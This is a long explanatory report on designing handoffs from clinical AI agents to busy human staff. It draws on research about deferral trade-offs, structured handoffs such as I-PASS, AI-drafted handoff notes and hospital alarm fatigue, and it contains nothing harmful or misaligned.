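# Designing handoffs between clinical AI agents and overloaded human staff

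## What it means for a clinical AI agent to hand a task back

A clinical AI agent is software that carries out several steps of a clinical workflow by itself. It might interview a patient who wants more blood pressure tablets, look up the last prescription and kidney test, and prepare the renewal. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) describes an agent that answers calls to cancer nurses, and *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) describes others that handle routine calls to clinics, including refill requests. An agent should not settle some cases alone, such as when a patient mentions chest pain during a refill call or the dose on the bottle does not match the record. It has to hand these cases to a nurse or doctor, who is usually already short of time. Designing the handoff means deciding in advance which cases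 to hand over, who receives them, what information to include, and what happens if nobody picks them up.

### Alarms, risk scores and agents

Hospitals have long had machines that alert staff. A bedside monitor sounds when the heart rate passes a fixed limit, and a risk score combines many measurements into one number, such as the chance that a patient has sepsis. Both only give staff information. An agent, as described in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026), plans a sequence of steps, carries them out through tools such as the patient record, checks the results and keeps track of context. In an example from *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026), an older tool returns a list of contacts, while an agent pulls the contacts, phones the clinics and checks the user's calendar for a free slot.

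Definitions of an agent differ on minor points. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, requires planning, some form of memory and adaptation to intermediate results, and excludes a mere chain of language-model calls. Ardic (2026) treats memory as optional. Both leave human oversight out of the definition, which is useful because whoever installs an agent chooses how closely staff supervise it.

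An agent holds a task and has to transfer it to a person, whereas an alarm only alerts someone who already has it. This difference matters most when the alert fails. If a monitor fails to sound, the nurse is still caring for the patient and may notice something anyway. But if an agent fails to flag a request, it completes the request and no human looks at it.

A deferral is the agent's decision to leave a case to a human instead of settling it. An escalation is a deferral marked as urgent or moved to a more senior or faster-responding person. The handoff is the transfer of the task, its information and the responsibility for it. Acknowledgment is the recipient's confirmation that they have received the task and accept responsibility for it. A message in an inbox is a deferral that hasn't been acknowledged, and the handoff can still fail in many ways.

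### Four decisions, and how each one fails

The agent first has to decide whether to defer to a human. It can make a missed deferral, such as renewing a patient's tablets even though the patient mentioned fainting, or an unneeded deferral, such as sending the nurse a renewal it could safely have processed. One way to trigger a deferral is a red-flag rule, which sends certain findings to a human immediately, whatever the agent's confidence or the staff's workload. Other triggers use the agent's estimate of its own confidence. A family of methods known as learning to defer trains a system to choose, case by case, between its own answer and a human's.

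Outside the red-flag rules, handoffs depend heavily on the software detecting its own limits. *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) compares the supervising clinician to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office. It argues that AI is much worse at recognising when to ask for help than at passing medical exams. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the models tested could answer, ask a clarifying question, abstain or escalate. Asking another question in response to a report of chest pain looks careful, but it keeps the patient waiting and does not hand the task back.

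A correct deferral can still go to the wrong recipient or arrive at the wrong time. A message about new breathlessness may land in the refill inbox on Friday evening and go unread until Monday, or a question about tablet size may wake the on-call doctor. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, argue that an agent has to stop early enough for a person to get the notice, reconstruct the case, decide and act. They count reviewer availability and the chance of reaching the patient as part of the safety margin. The same trigger can therefore be early enough on Tuesday morning but too late on Friday night. In their scheme, critical deterioration bypasses the queue and goes straight to urgent care.

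Then comes the question of what to say, where the characteristic failure is lost information. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, point out that system records are precise but hold only what someone set them up to capture, while people's own accounts carry intentions and hunches but suffer from forgetting. An agent's call log is a record of the first sort. It may contain every word of the conversation and nothing about what the receptionist noticed last week. Liu and Liu want the handoff to convey:

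- the clinical aim and the patient's current state
- what the agent has already done
- what remains uncertain
- which duties are still open, and by when
- why the agent stopped

Goodman and Morgan treat the right amount of information in a handoff as an open question, since with too little, patients get missed, and with too much, the important details are hard to find. A full transcript, for example, is of little use to a nurse who has ninety seconds to read it.

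Finally, somebody has to be responsible for a task until a recipient accepts it, or the clinic gets a task that nobody owns. Liu and Liu illustrate this with an invented patient on warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests. The patient is travelling when a test falls due. The agent reschedules the test, continues the approved dose, reports that the last result was in range, and closes the outreach task. Each step is defensible, but closing the task may delete the only reminder and leave nobody responsible for the postponed test.

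They propose that, by default, the clinical service responsible for a case stays responsible until another service accepts it. Notifying another service does not transfer responsibility, and if the recipient does not respond, the case goes to a backup. The agent cannot take responsibility in the meantime because, as Dinc and Ardic insist, accountability stays with licensed professionals. The health workers interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* likewise described software taking over the activity while they remained responsible for the results.

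### Where the human stands

Clinics can arrange human oversight of an agent in three ways. In the strictest, a human approves every action. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, note that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend such clinician review. They think this rests on the fragile assumption that people already short of time can also catch a complex system's errors. A reviewer who approves two hundred mostly correct items a day is at risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or overlook what it doesn't flag, despite other evidence.

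Under the second arrangement, the human receives only the cases the agent defers. This saves the most time but depends most on the agent deferring the right cases. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), from a workshop on autonomous care, makes the same distinction. At its second level of autonomy, a clinician must approve each medication change. At its third, the AI tells patients to adjust their dose under an approved algorithm, and clinicians step in only when readings cross a safety threshold.

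The third arrangement is audit, in which the agent acts and a human later checks a sample or all of its work. Audit may come too late to help the patient whose case is reviewed, but it is the main way to find missed deferrals systematically, because staff otherwise see only the cases the agent sends them. Audit therefore works best alongside deferral rather than in place of it.

These arrangements can follow one another. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a Utah prescription-renewal pilot designed to start with review before each renewal, then move to review afterwards, and finally to review of only the cases that the system escalates under its own rules.

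The label "human in the loop" is not much help in describing a handoff, because sources use it differently. Goodman and Morgan use it only for a person who checks outputs and takes the final action, and use "human on the loop" for a person who monitors the system and takes over hard cases. The online chapter *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* uses "human in the loop" both for a clinician who signs off every drafted note and for periodic review of an agent that sorts an inbox. It is safer to ask what the person sees and when. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, whose argument Duke Health's *Comment* summarises, would also ask whether that person knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it and can intervene in practice.

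### A clinic with 200 requests a day

Suppose an agent handles 200 patient requests a day and ten of them need a clinician. Sensitivity is the share of those ten that the agent sends to a human. Specificity is the share of the other 190 that it keeps. If both are 90%, the agent sends a human nine of the ten requests that need a clinician, along with 19 that don't.

The agent sends the nurse 9 of the 10 cases that need a human and misses 1. It keeps 171 of the 190 that don't and sends the other 19 unnecessarily. The nurse therefore receives 9 + 19 = 28 cases. Positive predictive value, the share of deferrals that were needed, is 9/28, or 32%.

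Suppose an agent handles 200 requests a day, 10 of which need a clinician, and it judges 90% of each group correctly. It defers 9 of the 10 requests that need a clinician and 19 of the 190 that don't, so about two in three deferrals are unneeded. If only two of the 200 requests needed a clinician, the same agent would still defer about 22 a day, and its positive predictive value (the share of deferrals that are needed) would drop from 32% to 8%. A positive predictive value measured in one clinic therefore does not apply to another with a different mix of patients.

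The missed case is one of the 172 requests that the agent closed and no one opened. An auditor who reads a random tenth of them has about a one in ten chance of finding it.

Making the agent more cautious, so that it defers on weaker signs of trouble, raises its sensitivity but lowers its specificity. How much specificity falls for a given rise in sensitivity depends on the agent, so the settings here are only illustrative.

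| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Needed cases sent | Unneeded cases sent | Total sent | Missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less cautious | 80% | 95% | 8 | 9.5 | 17.5 | 2 | 46% |
| Starting point | 90% | 90% | 9 | 19 | 28 | 1 | 32% |
| More cautious | 95% | 80% | 9.5 | 38 | 47.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Sends everything | 100% | 0% | 10 | 190 | 200 | 0 | 5% |

Going from the starting point to the more cautious setting catches one extra case every two days but adds 19 unneeded deferrals every day, or 38 for each extra case caught. Counting only these two kinds of error, the change is worthwhile if a missed case is more than 38 times as bad as an unneeded deferral. That is clearly true for possible strokes, but probably not for a refill request with a slightly old blood test.

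Zheng and colleagues found the same trade-off in a test on synthetic cases, with one author's labels as the standard. Adding a layer of rules to the largest of their five small open models (9.7 billion parameters) raised its sensitivity from 0.68 to 0.76 but lowered its specificity from 0.98 to 0.93. In the 200-request clinic, this change would catch less than one extra case per day and increase unneeded deferrals from about 3 to about 14. A better model can improve both sensitivity and specificity at once, which lowering the threshold on the same model cannot do.

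The analysis so far assumes that a nurse handles every deferral equally well, but performance varies with workload and timing. At five minutes per case, 28 deferrals take two hours and 20 minutes, including an hour and 35 minutes on cases that did not need a nurse. The more cautious setting takes nearly four hours. People who get many alarms that need no action start to answer them slowly or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. Time pressure also makes a nurse more likely to rely on the agent's summary without checking the record behind it. If a deferral arrives ten minutes before a shift change, the nurse who reads it may intend to mention it to the next shift but go home without doing so.

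These effects can undo the gain from caution. Suppose the nurse acts properly on 90% of the needed handoffs when there are 28 cases a day, but on only 80% when there are 47 or 48. At the lower volume, the agent hands over 9 of the ten patients who need attention, and 9 × 0.9, or 8.1, get it. At the higher volume, the agent hands over 9.5 of them, but only 9.5 × 0.8, or 7.6, get the attention they need, so the clinic is less safe even though the agent is more sensitive.

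### How much of this anyone has tested

Most of the evidence on whether real clinics behave like that is indirect. Researchers have studied hospital alarm records, staff accounts, incident files and handoffs between clinicians. They have also run experiments on how clinicians treat machine advice, built mathematical models of deferral, and tested language models on written cases. Randomized trials have tested AI alerts and AI sorting in live care, and there are some early records from agents in service. Few of these studies follow a case from an agent's decision to defer through to a human who accepts the case and acts on it.

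Evidence on the agents themselves is limited. Xu and colleagues grade the evidence for 29 agents from E0 (no peer-reviewed evaluation) to E3 (a randomized or similarly strong study of outcomes that matter to patients). Twenty of the agents are at E0, and none is above E1, which covers early observation or simulation. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review from September 2026, cites an earlier survey that found no multi-center prospective trials among 20 peer-reviewed studies of clinical agents.

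There is even less research on the handoff itself. *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence*, a scoping review from July 2026, found that its sources often mentioned escalation to a human, but none defined it in a testable way, with triggers, time limits and a fallback. Bishop and colleagues measured the quality of handover reports for 13 half-finished tasks in a simulated environment, but they estimated how much each report would help a successor without observing one at work.

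Liu and Liu sketch a direct test. An evaluator interrupts the agent partway through a case and gives a clinician the patient record alone, the record with the agent's raw history, or the record with a structured handoff, which in one version includes further support for tracking the case. The evaluator then records how long the clinician takes to accept responsibility, which open duties they recognise, and how good their next decisions are. No prospective trial has tested Liu and Liu's framework.

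For now, designers have to borrow from related settings, but Goodman and Morgan warn that what works best between two humans may not work best between an AI and a human. A nurse taking over from a colleague can ask what bothered them about the patient. An agent will also answer that question, but its answer may not be based on anything in the call, even if it is fluent.

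## How handoffs between clinicians fail, and what structured handoffs changed

Hospital staff hand over patients at every shift change, two or three times a day. The outgoing doctor or nurse goes through the patients with the incoming one, usually in a short conversation backed by a written list. This handoff, which American hospitals call sign-out, is the closest well-studied parallel to an agent's deferral, because a person who knows the case passes it to someone who doesn't and who has other patients to look after.

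### What gets lost at shift change

Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010) interviewed interns (first-year doctors) at a children's hospital in Chicago to measure how much information their sign-outs conveyed, and reported the results in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*. The outgoing intern predicted what the incoming intern would name as the most important information about each patient. The incoming intern, who could consult the written sign-out, then listed what they had taken away. In 52 interviews covering 72 patients, the incoming intern did not get the most important item 60% of the time, although the outgoing intern believed it had been communicated. The two interns also gave different reasons for 60% of the items, such as why a patient was on a particular drug. Both the outgoing and incoming interns still rated their handoffs highly.

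The 60% figure is probably higher than the share of items the incoming interns never heard, because some may have heard an item and ranked it lower. But ranking matters too when one doctor covers a whole ward at night. These handoffs also took place in better conditions than most. UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010) describes a designated room, supervision by senior doctors, and 10 to 15 minutes for the conversation. Chang and colleagues blame speakers' general tendency to overestimate how much the listener has understood.

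Incoming interns picked up 65% of to-do items and 69% of advice about what to do if something happened, but only 38% of plain facts. They are more likely to pick up "Repeat the potassium at six, and call the kidney team if it's above 6" than "her potassium was a bit high this morning", and the first contains most of the same information. This is useful to anyone designing automated messages, since software tends to produce facts.

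The effects of a poor sign-out are harder to measure. Researchers interviewed 26 interns about 82 patients they had taken over and collected 25 incidents that stemmed from the previous sign-out. Either the outgoing intern had left something out, such as a medication, an active problem or a pending test, or the process was weak, for example because the two interns never spoke face to face. In nearly all the incidents, the incoming intern was unsure what to do, which can lead to repeated or unnecessary tests. Because these are the interns' own accounts, they are better evidence of how sign-outs fail than of how often they fail.

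For *Consequences of inadequate sign-out for patient care*, Horwitz, Moin and Krumholz (2008) taped every sign-out by eight internal medicine teams at Yale–New Haven Hospital for 12 days. According to NEJM Clinician's account of the study, most of the residents had no formal education in sign-out and little supervision. Practice still varies widely. *Patient handoffs and multi-specialty trainee perspectives across an institution*, a survey of 687 trainees at Stanford, found that code status (whether to attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stops) was not consistently mentioned a third of the time for patients who had limits on it.

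The effort needed to find information also affects the accuracy of a handover. Bishop and colleagues cite an experiment in which junior doctors preparing a handover relied on memory for whatever took longest to look up, and made more errors as a result. An agent should do better here because it can open another part of the record with almost no effort.

### I-PASS, element by element

I-PASS is the best-known attempt to fix this. It is a fixed order for a handoff, spoken and written, and each letter stands for one element:

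- I, illness severity: how sick the patient is, stated first, so that the listener knows how closely to attend.
- P, patient summary: who the patient is, what led to the admission, what has happened since, the current assessment and the plan.
- A, action list: what the receiver has to do. If there is nothing to do, the sender says so.
- S, situation awareness and contingency plans: what might go wrong and what to do if it does, or an explicit statement that the sender expects no trouble.
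- S, synthesis by receiver: the receiver repeats the main points back, asks questions, and the sender corrects any mistakes.

An explicit "nothing to do" shows the receiver that the sender had no tasks to pass on, whereas a blank action list could also mean the sender forgot to fill it in.

Using I-PASS does not guarantee a good handoff. In *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents*, chief residents watched 38 handoffs between pediatric residents who were already using the format. The handoffs took place face to face, with time for questions, but half had at least one failure. Twelve lacked contingency plans, ten contained incorrect information, and in ten the residents did not put the sickest patients first.

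### The nine-hospital study

The main evidence that I-PASS makes patients safer comes from Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*. Nine pediatric residency programs in the United States and Canada each counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and counted errors for another six months at the same time of year as the first count. The programs started in three staggered waves. Research nurses searched records, incident reports and staff surveys for suspected errors, and two doctors classified each incident without knowing which period it came from. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

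| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm from care | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm from care that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Diagnostic errors | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The spoken handoff took 2.5 minutes per patient afterwards, compared with 2.4 before, so the gain did not come from longer conversations. Medication errors made up about half of all errors at the start, and their small fall could easily be due to chance. The best evidence for structured handoffs is therefore weakest for medication errors, the kind that an agent processing prescription renewals is most likely to be involved in.

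The study had no comparison wards without I-PASS, so something else that changed in the same year could have caused the improvement. A hospital might have replaced its record system, hired more nurses or started another safety campaign. Starmer and colleagues made this less likely by matching the seasons and staggering the start dates. Harm that no handoff could have prevented stayed about the same, as one would expect if the handoffs caused the improvement.

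There are still reasons for caution. The research nurses who looked for errors knew whether I-PASS had started. The two doctors who classified incidents agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Errors in taking histories and examining patients fell from 43 to zero, which better handoffs alone probably don't explain. Part of the drop may come from a change in how errors were recorded. Written and spoken handoffs improved at all nine sites, but error rates fell significantly at only six and rose slightly at two of the other three.

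Along with the mnemonic, the hospitals introduced a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play, a computer module, training for senior doctors, forms for observing and correcting handoffs, and a publicity campaign. The study cannot separate the effects of these parts.

Later studies mostly confirm that staff will adopt the format. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, checked 705 electronic handoffs and found that eight of nine quality elements were still better 18 months later. Readmissions, urinary infections and blood clots did not change significantly, though a study of this kind could miss a modest effect on fairly rare complications. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, a before-and-after audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, reports improvement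 in every element. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* describes the benefits for residents as clear but leaves open whether more experienced doctors will keep using the format.

### Does a handoff harm the patient by itself?

If handoffs lose this much information, we might expect patients who go through one to do worse. Anaesthesia allows a comparison, because a long operation can have one anaesthetist throughout or two in succession, but the two best-known studies have conflicting results.

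Jones and colleagues (2018) looked back at 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario. In about 2% of the operations, one anaesthetist handed over completely to another. Of those patients, 44% died, returned to hospital or had a major complication within 30 days, compared with 29% of the rest. After adjustment for recorded differences in patients and operations, the gap was 6.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 9.1).

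The HandiCAP trial (2022) randomly assigned 1,817 patients at 12 German hospitals to have a handover or not. A similar combined outcome occurred in 30% of patients with a handover and 33% without. The confidence interval ran from 6.8 percentage points fewer bad outcomes with a handover to 1.9 points more, which is hard to reconcile with harm as large as Jones and colleagues found.

Confounding is the most likely explanation. An operation that goes badly runs late, so it is more likely to outlast the anaesthetist's shift. The handover is then associated with a bad outcome it didn't cause. Randomization removes this problem. Adjustment had already cut the gap in Ontario from 15 points to about 7, but records rarely capture everything that makes an operation difficult.

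The two studies may also have looked at different kinds of handover. In HandiCAP, staff knew that a handover was coming and that researchers were studying it. In Ontario, handovers happened for various reasons, and some were presumably rushed. A planned handover may be harmless even if a rushed one is not.

The trial is only modestly reassuring about an agent's deferrals. An anaesthetist hands over to a named colleague in the same room, beside a patient on continuous monitoring, whereas a nurse may open a deferred refill request two hours after the call, with neither the sender nor the patient present.

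### Handoff notes written by AI

Hospitals have begun using language models to write handoff notes. In most studies so far, the model summarizes a case that one clinician is handing to another, so the studies test the model's writing but not an AI's decision to defer to a human.

*Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026) describes a review at Children's Health in Dallas, where surgeons use an AI tool to turn their notes into summaries for the intensive care nurses who receive patients after surgery. Nurses evaluated 117 summaries on nine qualities and rated the AI versions above the surgeons' own on seven, including thoroughness, usefulness and internal consistency. But the AI summaries were not always accurate or up to date, and those two qualities matter more than most of the other seven when a nurse is about to give a drug.

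Lindsey Patto, who presented the results, also said that the AI text, which spells out abbreviations in plain English, takes longer to read and sometimes makes a nurse wonder whether it matches what the surgeon meant. A surgeon's terse note can be hard to follow, but the nurse knows the words are the surgeon's.

Error rates elsewhere vary a good deal, partly because researchers count different things. DIHI, an innovation group at Duke, built a tool that summarizes patients for the incoming doctor in a heart and lung surgery intensive care unit. Reviewers manually fact-checked 8,924 outputs from 97 cases, and 98.4% passed. The figure does not give the share of summaries without any error, which could be lower. If each summary contained ten facts, each with an independent 98.4% chance of being right, about 15% of summaries would have at least one wrong.

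Jalilian, Barra and colleagues, in *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback* (2025), tested an AI assistant on a harder task: listening to simulated handoffs from the operating room to intensive care, writing a structured note and pointing out checklist items that nobody had mentioned. Its notes averaged 3.6 errors each, most often incorrect content. The 20 trainees found it no easier to use and no less work than a paper checklist, although a trial that small could only have detected a large difference.

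A discharge summary is also a handoff to the next doctor who sees the patient. At Stanford, 11 hospital doctors received AI-drafted summaries by secure email each night for ten weeks and could use or ignore them. Stanford University (2026) reports that doctors who gave feedback on 100 summaries found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented content in 2%. Omissions are harder for a busy reader to notice than inventions because nothing on the page looks wrong. These doctors knew their patients and could spot the gaps, but a nurse who receives a deferral from an agent may be meeting the patient for the first time.

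*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of records and reports on a model put into routine use at three hospitals in Taiwan. The model drafts each section of the handover from the patient's record, and a nurse revises and confirms the draft. The average time per patient fell from 3.5–4.3 minutes to 1.2–2.5 minutes, depending on hospital and shift. The earlier figures come from a single month, so some of the difference may have other causes.

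Nurses changed between 51% and 86% of the drafts before confirming them. Chen and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so we can't tell whether the unchanged drafts were correct or nobody read them closely. The reported review times can't settle this, because they are about 6.7 times the model's drafting time in every hospital, shift and month. That suggests both times were calculated by splitting one total in a fixed ratio, without separately measuring how long nurses spent checking.

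The Taiwanese system can also miss important older results. It pulls laboratory results from the past 48 hours and vital signs from the past eight hours, so it would leave out an abnormal laboratory result from three days ago that nobody has repeated, even if the next nurse needs to know about it. An agent should find the latest result of each relevant test, however old, and give its date.

Where these notes appear affects whether staff use them. In the Stanford test, doctors used some of the AI text in 57% of 384 discharges (epocrates, *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout*, 2026). At Duke, doctors disliked getting summaries through a Microsoft Teams channel, and DIHI is now looking at other interfaces, including the patient record.

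Another approach is to give the model a template that experts have designed for a particular transfer. ICU-PAUSE covers patients moving from intensive care to an ordinary ward. The American Thoracic Society's *ICU to Ward Transfer Summary* (2024) has fields for pending tests, high-risk drugs and changes to the patient's home medicines, and it requires the sender to mark the diagnosis as highly certain, somewhat uncertain or markedly uncertain. According to SCCM's *ICU-Ward Handoff Tool Is Easily Implemented and Adapted*, its developers encourage doctors to fill it in throughout the stay so that the last doctor does not have to reconstruct everything. *PAUSE-Agents* (Amagai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a pipeline of several AI agents to prepare the brief for this transfer and keeps a clinician in the loop.

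Software can also check a note for gaps before anyone sends it. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) trained models to find missing items in notes that follow SBAR, an older format (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). A small model trained for the task did much better than a prompted general language model, and better still when it first judged whether an item was required. But the versions with published figures for missing safety items caught only about three-quarters of those items, and all the notes were synthetic.

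### One case, written twice

Consider an invented patient who phones a clinic's agent for more blood pressure tablets. With the agent's questions removed, the transcript reads:

> Hi, yes, it's for my blood pressure ones, the lisinopril, I've got three left. Fourth of March, fifty-five. Same pharmacy, well, it's moved, but it's the same one. Every morning, yes. My daughter normally does this online but she's away till Sunday. No, no cough. Bit wobbly when I get up, I had to grab the counter this morning, but I've had that stomach thing that's going round and I've hardly eaten since Tuesday. Oh, and the heart clinic gave me a water tablet, two weeks ago, maybe three. I don't have the box here. No, I haven't passed out. No pain. Will it be ready by Friday? I can't drive at the moment so my neighbour's picking it up.

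Everything important is there, but a hurried nurse could easily take it for a routine refill with a question about the pharmacy. Lisinopril combined with a water tablet (a diuretic) and several days of poor eating can drop a patient's blood pressure and damage the kidneys. The agent leaves the renewal unsent and defers. As an I-PASS message, the same case might look like this:

| Element | Message to the nurse |
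|---|---|
| Illness severity | Urgent, today. Unsteady on standing and nearly fell this morning ("had to grab the counter"). Denies fainting or pain. |
| Patient summary | Woman, 71, asking to renew lisinopril 20 mg daily. Has hardly eaten since Tuesday with a stomach illness. Reports a new "water tablet" from the heart clinic, which is not on our medication list. Last kidney and potassium test five months ago, before the new tablet. Renewal not sent. |
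| Action list | 1. Phone her today, before tomorrow morning's dose. 2. Get the name and dose of the water tablet from the heart clinic. 3. With the prescriber, decide whether she should take either drug meanwhile and whether she needs a blood test. |
| Contingency plans | If she has fainted, is confused or cannot keep fluids down, send her for emergency care. If she does not answer, try the neighbour; her daughter is away until Sunday. |
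| Synthesis by receiver | "I will ______ by ______." Questions: ______ |

The message puts the near-fall first, although the patient mentioned it in passing. It adds two facts that were not in the call: the new drug is missing from the medication list, and the last blood test is out of date. It also lists the missing drug as a task because, by Chang and colleagues' figures, the reader is more likely to take in a task than a fact in the summary.

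The structured version could still mislead the nurse. If the agent had misheard "water tablet", or had changed "had to grab the counter" to "mild dizziness", the message would be wrong but still sound clear and confident. If the message quotes the patient's own words at important points and links each quote to that moment in the recording, the nurse can check them in a few seconds. The full transcript should stay available below the message.

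### What carries over to a machine sender

The patient summary and the action list are the easiest parts of a structured handoff to adapt for AI agents. An agent has the record open, does not get tired at the end of a shift, and can write "nothing to do" whenever that is true. Illness severity can be adapted only if the clinic defines each level, for instance that "urgent" means a call today. Otherwise the agent may mark too many cases urgent and cause alarm fatigue in staff.

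Contingency plans need more care. Clinicians can approve standard ones in advance, such as what to do if a patient on blood pressure tablets faints. But the plans a good colleague adds are often specific to the patient ("she'll tell you she's fine, so ask her neighbour"), and an agent can only pass those on if somebody wrote them down. ICU-PAUSE also has a separate field for uncertainty, which I-PASS lacks. An agent's message should probably include one, since agents often defer because they are unsure.

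In simulated tasks, Bishop and colleagues found that reports combining the system's log with a person's own account preserved more useful information than either source alone. Matching the two sources fact by fact before writing also produced much less misinformation than giving both to a language model and asking for a report. A substantial share of what people wrote was advice on how to continue the task, and Bishop and colleagues suggest keeping such remarks word for word and marking them as unverified. In a clinic, an agent following this suggestion would pass the receptionist's comment that the patient "sounded muddled last week" to the nurse unchanged and under the receptionist's name.

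Synthesis by the receiver is the element that needs the most adaptation. Between two doctors it takes a few seconds, and the sender can hear a misunderstanding at once, but nobody hears it when a nurse reads a message alone. Asking the nurse to write one line about what they will do, as in the example, restores part of this check, because software can compare the line with the action list and point out a missing task. Writing the line takes time, so a clinic might ask for it only in urgent cases.

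Questions are harder to replace. Vineet Arora, one of the researchers on the Chicago study, argued in 2010 that technology can supply information when a doctor needs it, but that the conversation is for judging what to do with it. An agent can take questions too, if each answer cites the passage in the call or record it came from. When neither contains the answer, the agent should say it does not know. The nurse will then have to phone the patient, so the message needs a working phone number and the hours when someone will answer.

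The I-PASS mnemonic was only one of seven parts of the program that Starmer and colleagues tested, and most of the others trained or observed the people doing the handoffs. A clinic that gives its agent an I-PASS template has copied only the easiest part, and would still need to show nurses how the agent's messages can go wrong and have someone regularly compare a sample of them with the original calls.

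## What hospital alarm and alert records show about overload

Even a clear handoff message helps the patient only if someone opens it in time. Bedside monitors, prescribing reminders and sepsis alerts already compete for staff attention. Many of these systems keep logs, which are good evidence of how often unnecessary alarms and alerts occur, but weaker evidence of how they affect the staff who have to respond.

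### Alarm counts in intensive care

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) counts every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. The hospital had set most of them to appear only as silent text, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

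Four nurse scientists then compared 12,671 heart rhythm alarms with the stored tracings and found that 88.8% were false. One patient produced 45% of these alarms, because the heartbeats looked too small in most of the monitor's leads for its software to count. Even if every alarm from that patient was false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false.

Many of the correct alarms were no more useful than the false ones. The monitors correctly detected 168 runs of ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, excluding those in one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Another patient, with a persistently irregular heartbeat, had a heart rate of 130 to 135 and a monitor set to sound above 130. That patient set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, and nobody raised the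 limit. An agent could likewise send a nurse a slightly high blood pressure reading every week for a patient whose doctor has already accepted that level.

Newer counts are also high, though from other settings. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a 2026 study of a Kenyan newborn unit, recorded 565,413 oxygen-monitor alarms, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mostly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerting. In some hospitals, staff ignored the alarms or deliberately switched them off.

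### How staff respond after many unneeded alerts

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital* (Bonafide et al., 2015) reports on 210 hours of video of 36 nurses at work. About 87% of clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% on the ward needed no action. The more nonactionable alarms a patient had set off in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to that patient's next alarm. This is consistent with alarm fatigue, but the study did not measure how busy each nurse was. Nurses may have responded more slowly because they also had more other work on shifts with many alarms.

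Reminders on a doctor's screen show a similar pattern. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted 19% of them. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

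Clinicians accepted drug alerts even less often, and the typical clinician accepted almost none. Clinicians who overrode a drug alert the first time overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient, which shows that repeating an alert rarely changes anyone's mind. Overriding is often the right decision, for example when the patient has taken the two drugs named in the alert together for years without trouble, so these figures don't measure how often clinicians made mistakes.

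Low acceptance may cause some repeated reminders as well as result from them, because a reminder that a doctor ignores can come back at the next visit.

Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians stop noticing a reminder as it gets older. They followed six new reminders, and responses peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Embi and Leonard (2012), whom they cite, found that responses to alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Whether responses decline over time may depend on how much the alert matters to the person receiving it.

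### Distrust or lack of time

People respond less as alerts increase, perhaps because they have learned that the alerts are usually wrong or because they have no time to deal with them. A clinic needs to know which explanation applies because the remedies differ.

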